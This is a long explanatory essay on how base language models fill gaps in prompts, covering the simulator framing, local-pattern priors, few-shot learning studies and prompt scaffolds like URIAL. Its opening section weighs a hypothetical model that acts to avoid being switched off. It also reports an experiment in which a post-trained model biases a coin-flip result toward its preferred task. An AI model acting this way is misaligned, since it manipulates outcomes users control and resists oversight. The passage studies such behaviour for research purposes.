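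Supporters of the simulator reading reply that the performer is an extra hypothesis with its own implications. If a network were an agent that cared about predicting text correctly, we should expect it to try to make text easier to predict, improve itself, and avoid being switched off. Pretraining doesn't reward any of this. At each step, the network predicts the next token of a document that already exists, and the training program doesn't add the network's predictions to the text or score their consequences.

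A commenter on *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Barnes's post from the previous section, explains why training doesn't reward a model for steering toward text that is easier to predict. Suppose two continuations are equally common in the training text, but the text after the second is much easier to predict. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on the choice. If it gives the second 0.7 and the first 0.3, the average loss rises to 0.78. Favouring the second doesn't reduce the loss on later tokens, because the training document determines what follows regardless of the model's prediction. Barnes points out that a network still benefits from computation at early positions that helps it predict later tokens.

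This is an argument about incentives, so it can't prove that no agent is there. The simulator argument itself assumes that the network has learned what its training loss rewards. Barnes also describes a way an agent might appear, which she calls speculative. A model that knows a lot about AI could start assuming that the text it predicts was written by a language model trying to maximise its predictive accuracy, and so come to behave like such a model.

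The available experiments favour the reply, within limits. Marks and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user offers two tasks, says that a coin flip will decide between them, and stops just before giving the result. In one prompt, heads meant a dice problem, which the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The post-trained model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, though it was completing the user's words, not its own. Across 50 such prompts, half of which assigned the preferred task to heads, it systematically favoured the result that would select its preferred task. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

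Kang and colleagues provide another check, although they weren't looking for agents. If a base model favoured text that is easy for it to predict, its own output should be more predictable to it than human writing. In the base models they tested, the two were nearly equally predictable. Neither result rules out an agent that only wants to play every part accurately, since it would have no favourite task and no preference for predictable text.

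### A store of local patterns

Another rival reading explains a continuation by the wording of the prompt rather than by characters. On this view, the network has learned that certain strings usually follow others, so a familiar string can determine what comes next regardless of what the rest of the prompt means.

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, turned part of this idea into a definition. They split a prompt into a task description T and the data D that follows it. The data creates a strong local prior if removing the task makes almost no difference to the next token:

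δ(p(· | T D), p(· | D)) ≤ ε

Here δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tokens, and ε is a small threshold chosen in advance.

Their example uses GPT-2, a base model from 2019. The prompt is "The alphabet except H:" followed by the letters A to G, separated by hyphens. The model gives H a score of −74.8 and I a score of −77.8. After the softmax, that difference of 3 makes H about 20 times as likely as I, so the model will probably write H even though the prompt excludes it. Without the instruction, the difference is 5.7 and H is about 300 times as likely. The instruction therefore makes H less likely relative to I, but not enough to override the familiar sequence.

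Douglas and colleagues use that effect to repair the output by multiplying the change in scores that the instruction causes by a constant and adding the result to the original scores. With a constant of 4, H falls to −101.6 and I to −93.8, so I scores much higher. On a set of tasks that ask for a variation on a common sequence, a constant of 2 raised the largest GPT-2 model from 0.4% correct to 26.6%, and OpenAI's base model davinci-002 from 13.6% to 27.5%. Across eleven models, some of them post-trained, and four sets of tasks, the method helped in 41 of 44 combinations.

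These results count against a strict local-pattern reading, because the repair could not work if the earlier instruction had no effect on the scores. They support a milder version, in which the model gives nearby wording too much weight. Douglas and colleagues also treat the repair's success as evidence that a model combines a distribution for the whole context with one for the local pattern. Their mixture raises each distribution to a power and multiplies the results, whereas the earlier formula summed over document types. The repair is consistent with their account, but it would also be consistent with any other in which instructions shift the scores in the right direction but not far enough.

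The models in that study are old, but recent ones show a similar weakness. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine post-trained models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so explaining it only requires counting the days. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. For 100 human participants, the figures were 50.5% and 80.5%.

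Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asking it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that familiar wording can lead a model to a wrong answer. The riddles are common online, so the models probably memorised them during pretraining, but the experiment didn't measure how often a base model makes the same mistake.

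Marks and colleagues also discuss altered riddles, but don't count the mistakes against their model. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may believe it. Similarly, a network may try to simulate a competent assistant and fail because of its own limits. This is a fair point, but it means that mistakes alone can hardly ever be evidence against a persona account. The memorisation result is more informative because the mistakes followed the wording of particular riddles.

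A base model's continuation of an altered riddle could be a bad answer and still be a good prediction of the next line. Nearly everyone who starts a text about a cowboy and a Friday is telling the old riddle, so a reader who comes across "Monday" might suspect a slip and expect "The horse is called Friday" to follow. To test this, one would compare a base model's continuations with what people write after altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues compared their models' responses with people's solutions, which answers a different question.

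### Does the word "simulator" add anything?

Barnes doubts that "simulator" adds much to the plainer statement that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data. She would rather think about what is in that data than about simulating the world in general.

Barnes worries that the word encourages people to expect too much. Suppose a prompt describes an expensive experiment that nobody has run, and stops just before the results. The model should predict made-up results, because if such a text appeared in the training data, a person would probably have made them up. Someone who thinks of the model as simulating the world might instead expect the real outcome. Similarly, adding the tenant's real address and the date to the prompt may produce a convincing account of a broken pump, but that account is not evidence about the boiler in his building. She also expects long stretches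 of generated text to drift away from anything in the training data as errors build up. One person who replied thinks that people who produce long texts with these models steer them a fair amount, by changing the prompt or choosing which branch to continue.

The main reply to Barnes is that "simulator" conveys something that "next-token predictor" leaves out. The training text comes from many different writers, so we should expect the model's behaviour to change when the context suggests a different writer. The commenter who makes this point also values the word as a correction both to treating a base model as a single rational agent and to dismissing it as a "stochastic parrot", a system that puts words together without any understanding. The commenter suspects that the framing seems like a simplification to Barnes because she already knows language models so well.

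Both sides have a point, because the two descriptions are useful for different things. Thinking of the model as a simulator helps a prompt writer remember that the implied author matters, and it gives researchers a reason to look inside the network for a representation of that author. But it doesn't supply any probabilities, so Barnes had to think about the training data itself to explain the answers about the missing blog post.

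### Five readings of the tenant's prompt

The table applies each reading to "Write a note to my landlord about the heating", typed many times into the same base model at temperature 1.

| Reading | How the gap gets filled | What many runs should show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | With a document and a writer that fit the line | Different documents and tenants, roughly as often as in similar text |
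| Persona selection model | In the same way, until post-training favours the Assistant | The same as the simulator reading |
| Role-playing agent | With the part the agent wants to play | The same again if it wants only accuracy, otherwise a lean toward favourite parts or easy text |
| Local patterns | With the most familiar wording after the last few words | Stock phrases that hardly respond to facts given earlier |
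| Next-token predictor | With whatever followed such text in the training data | The same as the simulator reading |

An experimenter could test the local-pattern reading by describing the landlord's quick repair at the top of a long prompt and ending the prompt with a letter opening that usually leads to a complaint. If the model's continuations are complaints however clearly the earlier text describes the repair, the nearby wording is determining the kind of letter it writes. The experimenter should also run the prompt without the repair and compare the probabilities, since the GPT-2 example shows that an instruction can greatly change the odds without making the continuation it calls for the most likely one.

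Continuations can also be used to test for an agent with a definite preference, as with the coin-flip prompts, provided someone names the preference beforehand. An agent that wants only to play each part accurately would write each note as often as a simulator would, so we couldn't tell the two apart from any number of continuations. We can't separate the simulator and next-token readings this way either, because they describe the same distribution in different words.

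## What do examples in the prompt tell a base model?

The tenant could show the model some notes instead of describing the one he wants. He types two earlier requests, each followed by the note he sent, and then adds the new line about the heating. This is a few-shot prompt. The examples are more text for the model to continue, so they change the probabilities of what comes next, as the reply marker did. It is less clear whether they can teach the model something new or only help it identify a kind of text it learned in training.

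### Few-shot prompting in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compares three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights don't change, so it can learn from the examples only by processing them as part of the prompt, which the paper calls in-context learning.

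More examples usually helped. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Across most tasks, larger models often benefited more from examples. Brown and colleagues point out that an instruction alone can be unfairly hard even for a person to follow. Someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what format the table should have or what to include, and seeing one finished table would make most of that clear.

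These scores don't show what the examples contributed. The paper's title calls the models learners, but a footnote leaves open whether they learn new tasks from a prompt or recognise patterns from training. The difference matters for unusual tasks, because if examples only help a model recognise a task, they can't get it to do one that its training text never contained.

### Translating French without examples

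Reynolds and McDonell argue that the examples in a GPT-3 prompt often serve for "task location", meaning that they indicate which of its existing abilities the model should use. Translation is a good test of this, because ten pairs of sentences are too few to teach anyone French. If the examples only indicate the task, a clear layout should be able to indicate it without them.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which compares a machine's output with a human translation. It calculates the shares of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the human version. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, on a scale from 0 to 100, and is lowered if the output is too short. Suppose the human version is "The landlord repaired the heating yesterday" and the model writes "The landlord fixed the heating yesterday". Five of the six words match,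 but only three of the five pairs, one of the four triples and none of the three runs of four do. Because one harmless synonym can lower a sentence's score this much, researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set.

The table gives the scores for two GPT-3 models, Babbage and the larger Curie. The colon layout has the labels "French" and "English". The translator prompt describes a masterful translator flawlessly translating the phrase.

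| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon layout | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon layout | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon layout | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Translator prompt | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

For Curie, two labels and no examples beat ten examples in OpenAI's format by 5.4 points, and adding ten examples to the labels gained only another 0.1 points. For Babbage, the labels alone did slightly worse than OpenAI's ten examples, though the translator prompt did better than both. So a few well-chosen words could do most of what ten examples did for these models.

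More examples might still help. With 64 examples, OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 38.3 for one with 13 billion, both higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples through OpenAI's service, and their reruns with one example also scored well below the published results. They assumed that Curie was the 13-billion model, but *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) puts it at 6.7 billion. Either way, the published 64-example score is higher than Curie's best. Reynolds and McDonell suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from outputs that don't attempt a translation, but they didn't check by leaving those outputs out.

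### How one example can make things worse

In the colon layout, a single example lowered Curie's score from 33.3 to 27.6 and Babbage's from 23.5 to 18.0. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and concluded that the model was treating the example's meaning as relevant to the next translation, as if both sentences were part of one story, which they call semantic contamination. They don't report how often this happened, so their explanation is less certain than the drop in scores.

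Two French sentences with English translations could come from a list of unrelated phrases or from a story printed in both languages. In a story, if the first sentence is about a fishing boat, the next may well mention the boat too. Ten sentences on unrelated subjects are very unlikely to come from a story. Reynolds and McDonell suggest either using many examples or adding text that makes clear the examples are independent.

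In OpenAI's format, one example raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 24.1. That format often left it unclear that a translation should follow, so the benefit of showing the task probably outweighed the harm of introducing a subject. The colon layout made the task clear without an example.

Similarly, if the tenant's only example is a note about a dripping tap, the model may mention the tap again in the note about the heating, because someone writing repeatedly to the same landlord might well do that.

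### Examples as evidence about a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives a mathematical theory of task location. It uses the mixture formula, with a "concept" that shapes a whole document as the hidden variable. One of its prompts lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies often go from a name to a nationality, so a model that has learned to predict biographies can use the same concept here.

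But a few-shot prompt is an odd document. A biography usually continues from the nationality to the occupation, and seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each join between examples is therefore misleading evidence about the concept. To prove that the right concept can win anyway, Xie and colleagues make several assumptions:

- Each training document has one concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and produces a token from each.
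- The language model has learned the probabilities of the training text exactly.
- The training text includes the concept behind the examples.
- The separator between examples, such as a line break, is not much more likely under one concept than another.

Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that the model's most probable answer approaches the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. This holds if each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the joins could give against it. Write θ* for the right concept and θ for a rival. Apart from their starting probabilities, the weight of the rival relative to the right concept after n examples is

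exp(n × rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) × ln [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

If rₙ settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. If each example is typically three times as likely under the right concept, and each join can favour the rival by at most a factor of 2, then each example multiplies the odds of the right concept by at least 1.5, and twenty examples multiply them by more than 3,000. If a join could favour the rival by a factor of 4, the proof would no longer apply. Longer examples help because both the question and the answer provide evidence, which helps offset the misleading joins.

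Xie and colleagues tested the idea on artificial text. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, from a mixture of five concepts, trained small networks on them, and then gave the networks prompts with 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. More examples no longer helped when the training text had only one concept. In-context learning failed when the training text consisted of random transitions between tokens. It also failed when the examples came from concepts absent from the training text, which suggests that in this setting examples could only select among concepts the training text contained.

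The artificial models also reproduced two peculiarities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt is distracting at first. Curie's colon scores of 33.3, 27.6 and 33.4 also fall and then recover, although the cause may be different.

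The theory leaves some results unexplained, even on its own data. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, networks of 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss on held-out text, 1.33, but the larger one got 84.7% right from examples and the smaller one 81.2%. *AutoElicit* (2024) also reports other researchers' finding that real language models violate the martingale property, a rule that Bayesian predictions follow when the order of the examples is irrelevant. For example, suppose a Bayesian predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 for the next label. If it generates that label itself and then predicts another, its probability for "positive" should still average 0.6 over many runs. The violation counts against treating language models as ideal Bayesian reasoners about interchangeable examples, but less directly against the theory of Xie and colleagues, which treats the examples as parts of one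 document rather than as interchangeable.

More recent work has looked for the inferred concept inside a network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, each of which counted as a task. The researchers could read the probability of each task, given the sequence so far, from vectors inside the networks. In a separate experiment, they moved this information from one sequence to another to test how the vectors affected predictions. The finding shows that training can produce this kind of inference. However, these models were purpose-built and had a short list of possible tasks, so it doesn't show that a large base model treats a landlord's notes in the same way.

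### When the examples have the wrong answers

If examples only help a model identify the task, their answers shouldn't have to be right. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving models 16 examples with randomly chosen labels, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". The test covered five base models, including GPT-3, and one model with extra training on learning from examples. In nearly all of them, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

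Other changes did more damage. When the models predicted a label from a text, replacing the real set of labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. In most set-ups, replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Removing the pairing of texts and labels made the models perform about as badly as they did with no examples, or worse. Much of the benefit of examples apparently came from the kinds of text, the available labels and the layout.

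Min and colleagues take this as support for Reynolds and McDonell's view that the ability comes from pretraining, but they disagree that examples are therefore unnecessary. They consider examples the easiest and least ambiguous way to indicate a task. They also caution that their tests covered only classification and multiple choice. On a set of financial sentences, the base model GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels. A letter has no short list of possible answers, so the tenant can't conclude from this result that he can safely use bad notes as examples.

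Wei and colleagues used a harder test in which the examples were consistently wrong. They swapped "positive" and "negative" in every example but scored the new answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples should then score below 50%. They used 16 examples of each class and models from several families:

- Small models hardly changed their answers and often stayed at or above 50%.
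- The GPT-3 base models fell to about chance, but no further.
- PaLM, a base model from Google, fell to as low as 31%.
- OpenAI's post-trained text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.
- Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall below chance.

Some large models, including a base model, followed examples that contradicted what the words usually mean. Instruction tuning made PaLM worse at this, even though it improved the model's use of meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues conclude that such tuning strengthens a model's existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones.

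Random and swapped labels are different kinds of evidence, which helps to reconcile the two studies. In a task with two labels, random labels agree with the usual meaning about half the time and support no other simple rule, while every swapped label supports the reversed rule. If each swapped example is nine times as likely under the reversed rule as under the ordinary one, ten of them multiply the odds in favor of the reversed rule by about 3.5 billion. An ideal predictor would then switch unless it had started out almost certain that nobody reverses labels. The small models didn't switch after 32 examples, so they either assigned practically no probability to the reversed rule at the start or failed to use the evidence.

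The problem also appears in models newer than those of 2023. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) used a similar test, comparing models' answers when the prompt had no examples, correctly labeled examples, or examples with inverted labels. It likewise concludes that small language models cannot flip their labels to match inverted examples.

### Recognising a task and learning one

The results make more sense if examples can help a model in two ways. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and then relies on what it already knows. In task learning, it learns a new rule connecting questions with answers. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two with base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. To isolate recognition, they gave the examples random labels. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions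 and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, with a new assignment for every prompt.

Recognition worked even in the smallest models. With eight examples, a GPT-3 model of 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance, but larger models and more examples added little. Learning improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct, meaningful ones. Pan and colleagues warn that this could still be an advanced kind of recognition, if the models map the arbitrary labels onto concepts from pretraining. Their test texts were ordinary English, so a model could still infer from the reviews that the task was about opinions.

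Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, made that harder by replacing some of the words in the texts with unrelated ones. In the reversible version, "school" might become "apple" every time, so a model could in principle work out the code. In the irreversible version, the replacement changed at each occurrence. Both versions replace the same words, so if a model does better on the reversible one, it must have used the consistent mapping.

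With 20 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model got 72.3% of coded Amazon reviews right in the reversible version and 64.7% in the irreversible one. With 50 examples, the gap grew from 7.6 to 10.1 points. Across four base models and four datasets, the gap was usually smaller and in a few cases absent. The instruction-tuned version of Llama scored higher overall but had a similar gap, as did the 70-billion-parameter base model. Fang and colleagues therefore give good evidence that base models learn something from examples, but not that they learn a lot.

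Task recognition and task learning may also use different parts of a network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for each, attention heads being the components that move information between positions in a text. Removing one group made models fail to recognise the task, while removing the other mainly lowered their accuracy. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) followed both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete, and that models did worse with examples when the competition was stronger.

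A model that answers correctly may still be unable to state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four post-trained models 100 or 200 labelled items with seven or eight attributes each. A hidden rule used only some of the attributes, and the examples ruled out every other rule of the permitted kind. The models labelled 67% to 83% of new items correctly, but when asked for the rule, they never named the right set of attributes and listed nearly all the attributes instead. Applying their stated rules gave only 50% to 63% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Someone who asks a model what it inferred from their examples may therefore get an answer that doesn't match how the model continues them. The study didn't test base models, which have had less training in answering such questions.

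### Two complaints to a landlord

Suppose the request in the tenant's first example is for a note about the kitchen tap, and the note is a complaint that it has been dripping for three weeks. In the second, the request is for a note about the front door, and the note is a complaint that it still doesn't lock. The prompt ends with "Write a note to my landlord about the heating" and the label that came before both notes.

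The examples make the format clear. Each request so far has led to a note, so a worksheet or a list of chores is now unlikely. The examples also suggest the landlord's name, the length and the tone. A few examples can convey a lot of this kind of information, and URIAL, a prompt that gets assistant-style answers from base models, uses only three.

But two complaints are also evidence that the third note should be a complaint. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a collection of notes like this contains only complaints, and a 0.8 chance that it is mixed. In a mixed collection, half the notes are complaints and one in eight is a thank-you note, so before any examples the chance of a thank-you note is 0.1, as in the earlier calculation. Two complaints have a probability of 1 in the first kind of collection and 0.25 in the second, so after seeing them the two kinds are equally likely, and the chance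 that the next note is a thank-you note drops to about 0.06.

| Prompt | Chance of a note | Chance that a note gives thanks | Chance of the wanted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0.195 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Reply marker, no examples | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Two complaints as examples | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Ten complaints as examples | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The two examples make the wanted note three times as likely as with the bare request, because they establish the format. They still do worse than the reply marker, which contains nothing about complaints. With ten complaints, the tenant would have been better off with no examples. As examples are added, the model gives a higher probability to whatever they have in common, including things the tenant never meant to specify.

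A model that sees only the tenant's examples can't tell which of their shared features he meant it to copy. Both notes fit the rule "complain about the thing named", but they also fit "write whatever the situation calls for", since the tap and the door both needed fixing. The two rules would give different notes for a boiler that now works. AmbiBench uses ambiguous tasks to test how models handle such choices.

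The purpose of the notes is just as uncertain. He may have written them to get a quick repair, or to have a record in case of a rent dispute. Either purpose could have produced the same two notes, but the two purposes would lead to different notes about the heating. Any unstated constraint he followed is uncertain too. If neither note threatens to withhold rent, he may have wanted to stay on good terms with the landlord, or he may not have been angry enough yet. Two notes without a threat make one less likely in the third, but don't rule it out.

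Replacing one complaint with a thank-you note would make the collection look mixed, so the model would be less likely to write a complaint by default. But the prompt still wouldn't show which kind of note the heating needs. A better pair of examples would give the reason in each request, such as "about the tap, which is still dripping" and "about the door, to thank him for the new lock". These would show that the message depends on the reason. They would help with the heating only if the tenant gave the reason in the last request too.

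## How can a prompt be built so that the likely continuation is the wanted one?

To get a particular text from a base model, a prompt writer has to begin a document in which that text would naturally come next. The beginning should also make other continuations unlikely. The heading "Thank-you notes to landlords" could be followed by a thank-you note or by advice on writing one. Adding "Dear Mr Hale, thank you for" makes the advice much less likely.

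Let W be the set of continuations the requester would accept, and s(x) the request x with a scaffold around it. The aim is to make P(W | s(x)) as large as possible. The probabilities of all continuations add up to 1, so P(W | s(x)) can be high only if the continuations outside W have a low total probability. Prompt writers can easily check that the wanted text fits a prompt but forget to check what other text would fit it.

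### Naming a task or a writer

Reynolds and McDonell use the word "signifier" for a pattern that brings out a behaviour the model has already learned. It can be the name of a task, such as "translate", a longer description, such as "rephrase this paragraph so that a 2nd grader can understand it", or a layout, like the two language labels in their translation prompt. A signifier is more compact than a list of examples, because "Translate French to English" covers every French phrase and each example covers only one. Reynolds and McDonell recommend examples when the task needs an unusual format that is hard to describe.

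A prompt can also name a person or scene that people associate with the wanted behaviour. In "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models", Reynolds and McDonell call this a memetic proxy. Instead of listing criteria for a good answer to a moral question, a user could ask what Gandhi or Ayn Rand would say. They recommend a dialogue between a teacher and a student for the user who wanted thoroughness, simple explanations and corrections but risked getting a comic quarrel. Readers already expect a teacher to do all three, so the behaviour is more likely to last. This advice, too, is based on their experience with GPT-3.

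Naming a skilled writer works similarly. The web has many translations by beginners, and a "masterful French translator" is unlikely to have written them. In the BLEU comparison, this wording did better than the plain labels for the smaller GPT-3 model but not for the larger one. A named writer also brings habits the requester may not want. If the tenant asks for the note a lawyer would write, he may get a formal letter that cites the tenancy agreement.

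Leaving the choice of writer to the model creates another gap. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a prompt about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person most qualified to answer a question. When the question was how to align artificial general intelligence with human aims, the expert in the resulting story was Elon Musk. That is believable in a story, since his name often comes up in discussions of AI, but a user who wanted the best-qualified person would probably have preferred someone else.

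### Sorting a list the way Python would

Janus, the author of *Simulators*, found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a demonstration of Python's sort function than when it was just a request for a sorted list. Aivean (2021), in *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*, used a prompt of this kind to test Codex, OpenAI's model for code. The prompt begins with an explanation that calling list.sort() puts a list of integers in ascending order, followed by an example.

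The likely reason is that the two prompts suggest different authors. A person sorting numbers by hand sometimes leaves one out or puts two in the wrong order, while a tutorial showing Python's output almost always has a correctly sorted list. Suppose 80% of hand-sorted lists and 99.9% of tutorial lists are correct. Even an ideal predictor would then make more mistakes after the first prompt, because mistakes are part of what it predicts. The Python prompt can't remove errors caused by the network's limits, because no program runs and the network still has to work out the order.

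The advantage doesn't appear in every base model. On lists of ten numbers, OpenAI's davinci-002 got about 60% right with or without the Python text. With 32 solved examples and no Python text, it got about 25% right. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B showed no clear difference between the prompts. Perhaps these models already treat a plain request as a request for a correct list, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

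### Marking where the answer starts and stops

The last few characters of a prompt can change the kind of text that follows. QSTN's *Guide*, a tutorial for software that runs surveys on language models, shows this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model. The prompt asks what the reader would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon and lists four options labelled A to D. With nothing after the options, the model continued ". Each option is answered by a percentage", which reads like more description of the survey.

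When the prompt ended with "Answer: (", the model wrote "A". The open bracket makes a letter the natural next token, and the program stops when the model closes the bracket. The model also wrote "A" when the prompt ended with "Participant response:" and a pair of angle brackets, as in the record of an experiment. QSTN shows only one output for each version and set the temperature to zero only for the last two, so these examples illustrate the effect but don't measure it. The guide warns that the markers don't guarantee a valid answer.

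A marker can ensure that an answer comes next without determining which one. In a separate run without the marker, QSTN restricted the next token to the four answer letters. Reading a book had a probability of 0.66 and taking a walk 0.23, with the rest divided between cooking and listening to music. At temperature zero, the model would choose the book every time. The prompt doesn't describe the person taking the survey, so the model is filling a gap when it chooses.

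A document rarely ends where the answer does, so a base model may follow a good answer with a second question. If the prompt makes clear how the answer will end, the program calling the model can cut the text there.

A marker can also come too early. If only an answer can follow it, the network has to produce that answer in a single token, without first working through the problem. For questions that take several steps, Reynolds and McDonell suggest a line such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", then adding "Thus, the correct answer is" once the working seems complete. In one of their examples, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x. It set out the steps but got the arithmetic wrong, arriving at 27 instead of f(9) = 81.

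### Fourteen conversations with an assistant

The transcript of a conversation with someone who answers requests is a natural scaffold for requests of any kind. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote such a prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). It contains 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an AI assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. A new request is added as the person's next turn. After the model finishes the assistant's reply, it generates the label that introduces the human speaker, and the program stops the model there.

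Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before they had any tests to aim for. They left models without a prompt out of their comparisons with human raters, because those models would very probably have broken the format or failed to stop. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt.

Askell and colleagues also wrote about 200 test cases on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour, each with a better and a worse response. They scored a response a to a query q by

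ln [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which measures how much the query raises the response's probability, and counted how often the better response scored higher. The prompt improved the results, and the largest base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, benefited most. It even helped with harmlessness, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. This fits the idea that the model infers a general character from the transcript, since most readers would also expect such an assistant to refuse.

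But the test only required the models to rank two responses written by someone else. Askell and colleagues found it ironic that the models did best on honesty, because the same models made things up in open conversation. They suspect that this is a lasting limit of prompting. A model that imitates its training text may produce a character who sounds honest but implies that it can book a flight, because an offer to book one is a likely next line in a transcript with a helpful assistant.

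A prompt this long takes up space on every request. It also made smaller models worse at programming tasks, though the versions with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. Those tests used models further trained on Python code, so they weren't quite the same base models.

### URIAL's three examples

Lin and colleagues got similar behaviour from base models with a much shorter scaffold called URIAL, which has 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every request. The opening text introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and explains the labels for queries and answers. Its rules require the assistant to be helpful and honest, give well-structured answers, avoid harmful content, and decline some controversial requests.

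Three solved examples follow. In one, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests reporting a crime to the authorities. In the other two, the user asks how a detective could get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and about renewable energy. The assistant answers both with a friendly line followed by numbered points. Lin and colleagues chose this style because plain examples led to answers that people liked less, even when the facts were right.

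They tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions, 800 of them ordinary and 200 designed to bring out harmful answers. GPT-4 rated the answers to the ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the other answers for safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. When people compared pairs of answers, they agreed with the automatic ratings 87.8% of the time. The table gives the average over the six qualities.

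| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their post-trained versions. Mistral scored 4.64 with a different set of three examples, so the result didn't depend on the original three. The small Llama model also scored higher with fixed examples in the chosen style than with examples picked for their similarity to each request, which scored 3.72. But the similar examples were in a plainer style, so the difference could come from the style, the way the examples were picked, or both.

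The average partly measures qualities that the scaffold demonstrates. One of URIAL's three examples is a refusal, and Llama 2 70B's safety rating rose from 1.50 to 4.96, which accounts for about 40% of the improvement in the average. Friendly openings and numbered points also suit a judge who rates engagement and clarity. But the helpfulness rating also rose, from 3.70 to 4.72, so the scaffold did more than make the answers polite. Lin and colleagues still think further training may be necessary for mathematics, programming and agents.

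### Later tests of URIAL

URIAL did less well on MT-Bench, a benchmark built by other researchers. In MT-Bench, the user makes a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with their post-trained versions on this benchmark. The post-trained version had the higher average score in all nine pairs, four of which are in the table.

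| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Post-trained, first answer | Post-trained, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
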